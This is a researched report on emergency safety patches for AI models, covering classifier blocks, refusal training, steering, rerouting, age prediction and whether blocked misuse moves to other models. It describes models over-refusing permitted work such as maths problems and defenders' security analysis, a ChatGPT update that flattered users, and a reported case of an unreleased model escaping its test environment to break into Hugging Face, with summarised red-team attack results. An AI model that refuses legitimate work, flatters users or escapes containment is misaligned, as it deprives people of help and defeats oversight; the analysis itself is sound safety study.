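These figures imply that cybersecurity had become the main source of blocks. If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, about three-quarters must have concerned cybersecurity for the total to fall by 55%. Biology had probably accounted for most blocks on Claude.ai before the August update. The difference partly reflects the inclusion of Claude Code and Cowork, but it is also consistent with the large reduction in biology blocks.

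Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a much smaller gap between the public and restricted versions. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards had little effect on this one demanding set of scientific tasks. September's 5.1-point gap was on a different benchmark, so the loss may not have shrunk by as much as these figures suggest.

Each remaining block could be more frustrating than before. Fable 5.2 still passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the fallback that Anthropic chose in June, but Fable has improved twice since then. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier therefore sees a larger drop in quality than in July. A 55% reduction in blocks may reduce the useful work that users lose by less than 55%. Organisations with legitimate specialist needs can apply for adjusted safeguards, but most users cannot avoid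 the fallback this way.

### What the published figures leave out

Applying Anthropic's percentages in sequence gives a rough picture of how the number of blocks changed. The table sets the launch level at 100 for each subject and assumes all the reductions apply to the same kind of traffic.

| Stage | Cyber blocks | Biology blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June | 100 | 100 |
| Patched Fable 5, 1 July | Above 100, amount unknown | 100 |
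| Biology update, 7 August | Unknown | 15 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | 40 | 15 |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | 16 | 9 |

The cyber figures for September and November assume that Anthropic measured the 60% reduction in Fable 5.1 from the launch level. If Anthropic measured it from the patched Fable 5, the true values would be higher. For example, if the June patch had doubled cyber blocks, Fable 5.1 would have had 80% as many cyber blocks as Fable 5 had at launch, and Fable 5.2 would have had 32%. The table also mixes reductions in false positives with reductions in all blocks, because Anthropic did not use the same measure each time.

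The unknown entry for July is the most important gap in assessing the patch. Anthropic said that the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests "more often", which could mean 1% more often or three times as often. To measure the increase, outsiders would need the false-positive rates of the launch classifier and the patched one on the same sample of ordinary coding requests.

Anthropic could probably calculate those rates. It has already compared Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on sampled traffic, using an AI grader to label the requests. It could run both June classifiers on a similar sample and have people check some of the labels. The rates would still depend on how the grader separated harmless from dual-use work, but they would be far more informative than the phrase "more often".

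The evidence on missed harm after each loosening is also incomplete. It is strongest for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers caught essentially all the harmful cyber examples in Anthropic's test set. Fable 5.1 was also about as resistant as Fable 5 to an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts per task and adapt after each block.

Outside testers also found little. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by also using a second, less capable model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for two of the dual-use ones.

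Attacks can still succeed on requests that safeguards reroute to a fallback model. paddo describes an evaluation in which Anthropic ran a particularly strong attacker against Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. The safeguards rerouted 64% of requests, and attacks succeeded only on those, never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. A test that counts each rerouted request as safely blocked would miss these failures.

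Anthropic says the safeguards for Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. It said only that the classifier still generally caught what it should after the August biology update. Neither statement gives the share of dangerous requests that got through before and after each change.

That share is difficult to measure in live traffic. If 10 requests in a million were harmful and the classifier missed 1% of them, only one request in ten million would be a miss, so reading a random sample of allowed requests would almost never uncover one. A more practical test would be to run each new classifier and its predecessor on the same fixed set of attacks, then repeat the comparison with new attacks aimed at whatever the looser version had begun to allow.

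## Retraining and rerouting after an incident

The July patch to Fable 5 added a classifier and left the model unchanged. A developer can instead retrain the model to refuse the kind of request that caused the incident, or send such requests to a different model. Retraining tends to make the model also refuse harmless requests that resemble the training examples. Rerouting changes neither model, but it requires a detector to identify which requests to reroute, and the detector also makes mistakes.

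### How refusal training reaches harmless requests

To train a model to refuse, a developer usually collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal and adjusts the model until a refusal becomes its likely reply. The developer also mixes in harmless requests with proper answers, so that the model stays useful. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

total error = α × error on harmful requests + (1 − α) × error on harmless requests

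The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the model learns only from refusals.

The training examples don't show the model which part of a request was harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training links the whole request to refusal, so the model may later refuse someone who wants help with an honest video. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

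To find the triggers, they gave each harmful training request to GPT-4o, which listed the harmless parts and rewrote the request without the harm. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten request, they repeated the process.

They then gave the rewritten requests to a small open model, a version of Llama 3 without its usual safety training. It refused 3.6% of them before training on refusals and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples were given four-fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%. That rate fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o rewrote the requests again and dropped several details, such as the filing cabinet. The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training examples, but still far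 more often than before the training.

The remedy is to turn the triggers into harmless training examples with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 model as percentages.

| Test | Before training | Trained with 22,000 general examples | Trained with 248 matched examples |
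|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database requests refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

With the general examples, the model refused nearly every maths problem, although it had seen far more harmless requests. The matched examples almost eliminated these refusals, but the model also answered more harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but in these results refusals stayed above that level on every harmless test.

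The signal detection measure d′ is higher when a model is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. For SorryBench requests and maths problems, d′ was 0.5 with the general examples and 3.7 with the matched ones. For SorryBench requests and ordinary chat, it was 2.0 with the general examples and 2.2 with the matched ones, so most of the improvement on chat came from the model becoming less likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless.

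The training method also matters. When the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning, with a rule that checked whether each answer was harmful, it refused no maths problems even with the general examples, but it still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The matched examples cut that to 57.1%, but the model then answered 25.3% of the SorryBench requests.

These models are small and began with little or no tendency to refuse, so another round of safety training may have a weaker effect on a commercial chatbot that has already had years of it. The researchers also used a rough method to count refusals, searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Still, the remedy is practical in an emergency, because a developer who has collected a few hundred harmful requests after an incident could have another model write the harmless counterparts the same day. Sangfor's gambling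 classifier relied on the same principle, with harmless training examples that were all about gambling.

### A patch made of numbers

Arif and colleagues, the source of some of the earlier figures on safety instructions, wanted a repair that a company could send to customers between major releases. Their patch is a learned prefix that the software puts before every request. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it, and the prefix is 50 such lists that don't have to match any real word. Training adjusts only the numbers in these lists.

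The developer first trains the prefix to make the faulty model imitate a safer model's answers. The developer then trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, treating the safer model's answer as preferred and the faulty model's as rejected. The developer needs nothing from the safer model except its text, so the two models can come from different companies.

The prefix added 0.003% to the parameter count of a version of Llama 2 with about seven billion parameters. It took up 4.71 megabytes, while the whole model took up about 13 gigabytes. It needed 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with about 96 for retraining, and slowed the model's answers by 2.5%. A common alternative, which adds small trainable parts throughout the model, reduced toxic language slightly more but slowed answers by 24%.

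The prefix worked much better than a written instruction. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer fell to zero on Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3. Three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models failed on the patched ones.

The effect on writing quality is less clear. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and a low value usually means fluent prose. On Gemma it rose from 2.25 to 9.02. The plain safety instruction raised it almost as much, to 8.67, so part of the rise may reflect refusals replacing detailed answers. The fluency figures also call for caution because, on all three models, the patched and safer versions have identical perplexities to four decimal places, even though the printed sample answers differ slightly.

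A separate patch against toxic language shows that the side effects depend on the model. On Llama 2, it cut the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic answer from 92.5% to 18.3%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped only from 45.7% to 45.1%. On Aya-23, a multilingual model, the toxic share fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%, including a fall from 66% to 52% on computer security questions.

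### Damage close to the repair

A patched model may start refusing harmless questions about the subject of the patch, and exam scores can miss this. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly in *PatchBench*. They ran 15,314 harmful prompts through eight open models and kept 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given usable harmful help.

For each case, the researchers generated 29 similar prompts. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose but changed the wording, language, spelling or punctuation. Five kept the form of the original request but made its purpose harmless, and five used the original's alarming words in a harmless question. A precise repair should make the model refuse the original prompt and the 19 harmful variants, and answer the other ten.

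The researchers tested activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the trained model. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. CAST pushes only when the internal activity meets a condition, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to signs of harm. AlphaSteer learns limits meant to protect harmless requests. The table gives percentages for two of the four main models tested, except for the change in MMLU, which is in percentage points.

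| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no patch | 31.2 | 2.9 | – |
| Llama 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 26.2 | −2.5 |
| Llama 8B, AdaSteer | 88.5 | 34.7 | −5.8 |
| Llama 8B, AST | 88.4 | 52.2 | −6.2 |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5 | 29.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B, no patch | 18.2 | 1.2 | – |
| Gemma 4B, AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 5.2 | −10.2 |
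| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 87.6 | 13.3 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 87.1 | 71.6 | −17.2 |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | 58.5 | 23.2 | −0.5 |

With CAST, Llama's exam score stayed almost the same, but its refusals of harmless neighbouring requests rose tenfold. A developer who checked only the exam would have missed this. With AdaSteer, Mistral's refusals of such requests rose only from 0.8% to 4.0%, but its exam score fell by almost 12 points. Developers therefore have to test a patched model on both the patch's subject and unrelated work.

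Models also mistakenly refused prompts without alarming words. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same form as the harmful one, even without its dangerous vocabulary. Xue and colleagues found that retrained models similarly refused requests that kept only the harmless parts of the original.

Canesse and colleagues did not test retraining, and these models are small. The harmless prompts were also as close as possible to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals than the table shows. People who work on the subject of the patch, such as security staff after a hacking incident, are the most likely to be refused.

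### Partial answers instead of refusals

PatchBench credits a repair only when the model refuses a harmful prompt. A model could instead give a safe answer, which may be partial or general, that leaves out the risky detail. Since 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to do this with a method called safe completions, which teaches them to help as much as they can within safety limits. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the method as part of GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025.

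Someone who asks how to open a locked filing cabinet might learn how such locks work and when to call a locksmith, but not how to force one. This method suits requests with an unclear purpose because the model can offer something useful without first deciding whether the person is a thief. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT should likewise discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons but leave out operational instructions.

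There is little evidence on how well safe completions work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, but the two models also differ in many other ways. In Jordan's tests of August 2026, GPT-5 mini still refused many of the harmless prompts in the newer test sets. If OpenAI trained this smaller model with safe completions too, the method has not come close to ending over-refusal.

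Partial answers also make lost usefulness harder to measure. If a nurse asks about a dangerous dose and gets a vague paragraph, a test that searches for "Sorry, I cannot" would count the request as answered, even though the paragraph left out information the nurse needed. PatchBench would make the opposite error and count a safe partial answer to a harmful prompt as a failed repair. A fair test would have to measure how much of the needed information each answer contained.

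### Rerouting people in distress

OpenAI combined retraining, stricter classifiers and rerouting after a lawsuit in August 2025 over a teenage boy's suicide. Since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, reply with empathy and suggest a crisis line. In a statement on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the effect of this training could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The classifiers had also let some content through because they underestimated its severity, so OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds.

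Microsoft had responded to Bing's trouble with long conversations by limiting their length. OpenAI let people continue, with reminders to take a break. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that OpenAI would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

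Unlike Anthropic with its fallback, OpenAI sent people to a model it considered better for the purpose. It also avoided refusing outright, which might have sent a person in distress to a less careful source.

Some users objected when the company began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" to GPT-4o's responses (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the system switched models for single messages, on sensitive and emotional topics as well as acute distress, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A user who didn't ask might notice only a change in tone.

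On 3 October OpenAI also updated the default model, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results in three areas. An undesired response is one that falls short of the company's written guidelines.

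| Area | Fall in undesired responses in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Responses that passed the automated test, August's GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

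All three methods suggest a real improvement, but their estimates of its size differ. On the automated test for severe symptoms, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. Clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had described as worse than August's GPT-5. The conversations may have differed in difficulty. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its progress, which could make the automated results look better than clinicians' ratings would. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

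OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the dangerous conversations, but it gave no figure for unnecessary interventions. False positives are probably hard to avoid because these conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contained signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would reroute 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 by mistake.

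Even that ratio may be acceptable, because a mistaken reroute does little harm if the second model answers well, while missing someone in danger can be fatal. The ratio would be harder to defend if the second model lectured a novelist or gave a bereaved person a list of phone numbers instead of a conversation. OpenAI's published figures don't show how often that happens.

The closest thing to such a test came with a 2026 update that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that emerge gradually. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but an average over everyday chats could hide worse answers for the few who often discuss suicide or violence for good reasons, such as counsellors and crime writers.

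### Teenagers, and adults mistaken for them

In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. By April 2026, trained staff were reviewing possible cases before an alert went out, and OpenAI was preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

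Parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents set up the controls. On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages. It had prepared this measure for months, which makes the measure closer to a planned safeguard than an emergency patch. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including account age, the times of day the account is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 get restrictions on graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and some other material. The restrictions also apply when the age estimate is uncertain.

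That default protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. They could get out by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie video or, in some cases, an official document. Many objected less to the extra step than to handing over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age.

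The problem can also affect people who have used the adult version for months. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new estimate can move an account into the teenage version even if its owner gave an adult date of birth. The owner then gets an email and can verify their age at any time. Once they do, OpenAI stops estimating it. Persona deletes the selfie or document used for verification within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it.

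The only published error rate is for minors mistaken for adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system made this mistake about 12% of the time. OpenAI could lower that rate by restricting more accounts in doubtful cases, but more adults would then have to prove their age. Without a published rate for adults mistaken for minors, nobody outside the company can tell how many adults each improvement for teenagers inconveniences.

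The restrictions later became a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) says that users go into it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system classifies them as under 18. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch.

Some of the protections worked, but the alerts to parents did not. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent's and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without setting off an alert. Longer conversations, of up to an hour, about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder didn't set one off either. The tests don't show whether the software missed the danger or the staff who review cases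 didn't act in time. The system wrongly restricts some adults, and in these tests it also failed to warn parents in the cases the alerts were meant for.

### Removing the faulty change first

When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI had the simpler option of restoring the previous model. It did so after a stopgap edit to the system prompt, before it had worked out how to train a better model. The company traced the problem to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened an older reward that kept flattery in check.

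Restoring the old model gave users back a system whose faults OpenAI already knew. It required no examples of flattery paired with corrections, so it avoided the risk that hurried training would teach the model to react to harmless cues, for instance by withholding praise from people whose work deserved it.

OpenAI could not solve the August 2025 problem this way, because no single update had caused the weakness in long conversations and, by its own measure, the older GPT-4o handled mental health emergencies worse than GPT-5. Rerouting at least let the company move sensitive messages away from GPT-4o while keeping that model available for everything else.

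If a good earlier version exists, restoring it also gives the developer time to retrain carefully. OpenAI could study the April update for weeks while people used the old model. A developer who leaves the faulty model running has to choose training examples while the harm continues, and has less time to test whether the new training affects how the model responds to harmless requests.

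## Where the harm goes instead

A patch can block every request it targets without making anyone safer, because people can take the same request elsewhere. For example, anyone whose request the July 2026 patch to Fable 5 blocked could have got the same help from a weaker model. Developers have published almost nothing that shows whether people did so.

A patch can also hurt people who meant no harm, such as a security analyst whose request looks like an attacker's. This kind of false positive leads to harm elsewhere only if something worse follows, for example if the attack the analyst was investigating does more damage.

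### What would prove displacement

A police crackdown on one street may just move crime to the next. Criminologists call this displacement and have a well-developed test for it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a guide for police, recommends counting crimes before and after the crackdown in three areas. The response area is where the police acted, and the displacement area is where offenders would plausibly go instead. The control area resembles the response area, but the crackdown can't have affected it. The displacement area shouldn't be too large, because a few extra burglaries would not show up in the figures for a whole city.

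For an AI patch, the response area would be the patched chatbot and the displacement area might be a rival chatbot. The control could be a kind of misuse that the patch doesn't affect. Proving displacement would require a fall in harm on the patched chatbot and a rise on the rival that the general trend can't explain. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* strictly requires the fall. If a patch hasn't reduced harm in its own system, a rise elsewhere must have another cause.

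That paper's measure is the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, for which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives this formula:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R, D and C are the counts in the response, displacement and control areas, and the lowercase letters b and a mean before and after. If the response worked, a WDQ of −1 means all the harm it prevented moved elsewhere, and 0 means none did. A positive value means harm also decreased in the displacement area.

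Suppose a patch cuts one chatbot's harmful answers from 200 a month to 100, while a rival's rise from 100 to 150 and an unrelated kind of misuse rises from 400 cases to 500. Misuse was probably growing everywhere. The WDQ accounts for this by dividing each chatbot's count by the number of unrelated cases. That ratio rises by 0.05 for the rival and falls by 0.30 for the patched chatbot. The WDQ is therefore 0.05 ÷ −0.30, or about −0.17, which means that about a sixth of the gain moved to the rival, rather than the half that the raw counts suggest.

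Real counts of this kind are hard to get because a developer sees only its own traffic, and nobody counts the misuse of models that people run on their own computers. The table applies the test to one drug policy and to four claims about AI safeguards.

| Claim | Fall where the restriction acted | Rise elsewhere | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of OxyContin, a painkiller, moved to heroin | Measured | Measured | States with less misuse |
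| Attackers moved to unrestricted AI models | No figures | Reported without figures | None |
| Refusals let attacks do more damage | No figures | Refusals counted, damage not | None |
| Blocked users moved to other AI models | No figures | Individual accounts | None |
| Refusals sent people in distress to worse help | No figures | No figures | None |

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. People who misused the drug crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. Misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

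The timing alone proves little, because states were also monitoring prescriptions more closely and Florida was closing clinics that sold pills freely. To separate these causes, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. The new pill should have mattered most where many people had misused the old one, and the misuse rate ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. In simplified notation, their model was

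Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × M(s) + error

Y is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t. α accounts for lasting differences between states, and γ accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. M is the state's OxyContin misuse rate before the change. δ is how many more heroin deaths per 100,000 people a state had in a given year for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse.

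δ stayed near zero until 2010 and then climbed, as expected if the new pill caused the rise. Before the change, a state's misuse rate had almost no correlation with its heroin deaths (0.019). By 2013, each extra point of earlier misuse went with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in the main models, depending on the control variables. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which makes other opioid policies a less likely explanation. The result also held without Florida.

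Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. In a state of five million people where misuse fell by half a point, that would be about 78 extra heroin deaths a year. They attribute up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. They found no effect on total overdose deaths, although their estimates for prescription opioids were imprecise.

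In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Opioid use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They calculated that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented. Heroin deaths also grew faster in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get.

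The later results were worse. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarises a follow-up by Powell and Pacula with data to 2017. By then, total overdose deaths had risen more in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher before the reformulation. From about 2013, those states also had a larger rise in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs. Powell and Pacula infer that the new pill helped illegal drug markets to expand. An evaluation ending in 2013 would have found no overall effect.

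Not everyone blames the new pill. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied West Virginia, where most opioid pills were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, not OxyContin. They tested which date best marked the turn towards deaths from heroin and fentanyl. The peak in total pill shipments, in the third quarter of 2011, fitted better than the release of the new OxyContin a year earlier. But the study has no comparison state, so it can't separate the effect of either event from other changes at the time. It also mainly disputes which cut in supply pushed people towards illegal drugs, rather than whether one did.

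### What carries over to AI

The new pill still relieved pain for patients who swallowed it whole, so the change had few false positives, but the harm still moved elsewhere. An AI patch that never blocks an honest user could fail in the same way if determined users can switch to another model.

Researchers could also use this method to study AI patches. A patch usually reaches every user at about the same time, as the new pill did, so there is no unpatched group for comparison. Researchers could instead compare groups that had relied on the blocked function to different degrees. If a cybersecurity patch drives people to other models, the switching should start after the patch and be greatest at companies whose staff had sent the most security requests beforehand. A developer could share the number of requests from each company without revealing what anyone had asked.

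The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Many OxyContin users were physically dependent on opioids, so giving up was far harder for them than for someone who wanted a chatbot to write an insult. Heroin was also more lethal than the drug it replaced, whereas an attacker who moves from the strongest AI model to a weaker one may do less damage. In that case, the patch has reduced harm even though the attacker hasn't stopped. But a person in crisis could end up worse off by moving to a chatbot with no training for such conversations.

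Researchers could also count heroin deaths from death certificates. There is no comparable record of crimes or injuries involving an AI model, let alone one that names the model.

### Restrictions that didn't move the harm

OxyContin is an extreme case, and most evidence from policing is more encouraging. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises Guerette and Bowers's review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. The evaluators checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement to other places with the original reduction in crime, and on average the projects still reduced crime overall.

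Several of the projects resemble a patch. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and other robberies did not rise. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no visible rise in other crimes that the fraudsters might have tried.

These results may undercount displacement. Offenders can move to places that share no data, or to crimes that victims rarely report. Most evaluations also follow a project for less than two years, and the worst effects of the new OxyContin took longer than that to appear.

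According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, what they know how to do and what other opportunities are nearby. If the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal, but a person with an addiction might.

Someone who asks an image generator for a cruel picture on a whim is like the casual shoplifter and may well give up after one refusal. But it is easy to open another chatbot that works in much the same way, so patches may displace more casual misuse than locks and guards displace casual theft. A professional attacker has the motive and skill to switch as well as the opportunity, and will likely move to another model, though nobody has measured this.

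Many emergency patches address harm that no one was trying to cause. Nobody wanted Google Photos to label people as gorillas, so when Google blocked the label, no one went looking for another app that would do it. The same is true of ChatGPT's false statements about Brian Hood and Grok's remarks about South Africa. A patch for such a fault can still annoy users or leave the cause in place, but it doesn't lead anyone to seek the same harm elsewhere.

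### Security staff who lose help during an attack

In August 2026 Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, published *The Safety Penalty*, about safeguards that get in the way of security work. The penalty is the time defenders lose when a model won't analyze malicious code or explain an exploit. Talos argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose models that don't refuse.

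Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and when staff first tried commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that blocked the work as Claude Opus and Fable.

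This is good evidence that safeguards can stop legitimate work at a bad moment, but how much damage they did in this case is less certain. Talos writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was and reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log away from outside companies. Hugging Face told other defenders to have such a model ready in advance, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

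The cause of the block is also uncertain. By mid-July, Fable 5 had both its launch classifiers and the emergency patch. Neither account reports which of them stopped the requests, and Opus had its own safeguards.

The case is even weaker evidence on whether attackers move to other models. OpenAI had removed the attacking model's safeguards for its test, so no restriction had driven the attacker to another model. Talos also writes that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own machines after AI companies banned them. That is plausible, because such groups have the motive and the skill, but Talos gives no figures. Even a confirmed case would be a response to an account ban, not to a patch that blocks one kind of request.

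In the benchmark from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of students defending computer networks in a competition, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of defenders' legitimate requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused most often when asked to help secure a system's settings (43.8%) or analyse malicious software (34.3%).

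The models refused more often when students said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned a defensive role or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have explained themselves more often when a request sounded dangerous, so the researchers also rewrote the requests without the explanation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, and the models may have learned to associate the claim with attacks.

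The measured refusal rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method found refusals in 50%, while human readers found them in 35%. Log analysis, the task that the commercial models blocked for Hugging Face, drew no refusals in the competition, perhaps because the students' requests about logs contained few attack commands. The models tested are also old, and newer ones have stricter cyber classifiers, so the benchmark can't predict how often current models would refuse a defender.

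The paper also doesn't report how each team's refusal rate compared with its competition score, though the researchers had planned to make that comparison. If teams with more refusals had lost more of their systems, that would have been the first evidence that refusals make attacks worse. A similar competition could test this properly by giving half of the teams a model with its cyber safeguards turned off.

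Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Defensive Refusal Bias* recommends that models work out a user's intent and take authorisation into account. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging the technical content of a request instead of relying on stated intent. Their framework weighs how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is and how complex the work is against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need such help.

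Judging content seems safer when the developer can't verify who is asking, since anyone can type "I'm on the blue team". It would still block some defenders, because reconstructing an attack can require the same technical detail as carrying one out. Checking identity outside the conversation is probably the only way to distinguish those defenders from attackers.

### People who switch to another model

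Anthropic offers such a check, but at least one user found it too slow and intrusive. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he worked on. It found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to wait several working days, hand over an identity document and give up some limits on how long Anthropic kept his data. He used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 instead, and it confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

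His own story doesn't support his conclusion that Anthropic has made the world less safe, because the flaw got fixed and he lost only time and patience. The longer-term effect could matter more. If people who switch models for one blocked task start using the other model for everything, the first developer can no longer spot misuse among them, and the other model may have no safeguards at all.

A single blog post can't show how common this is, and neither can anecdotes about customers of Joseph Perla's routing company who wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interrupted work. But a company like Perla's could measure the effect, because it sees requests to many models. It could group customers who do similar work by whether a new patch blocked their requests, then compare how much of each group's traffic had moved to other models a month later. The customers need to be similar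 because people also change models for price, speed and quality.

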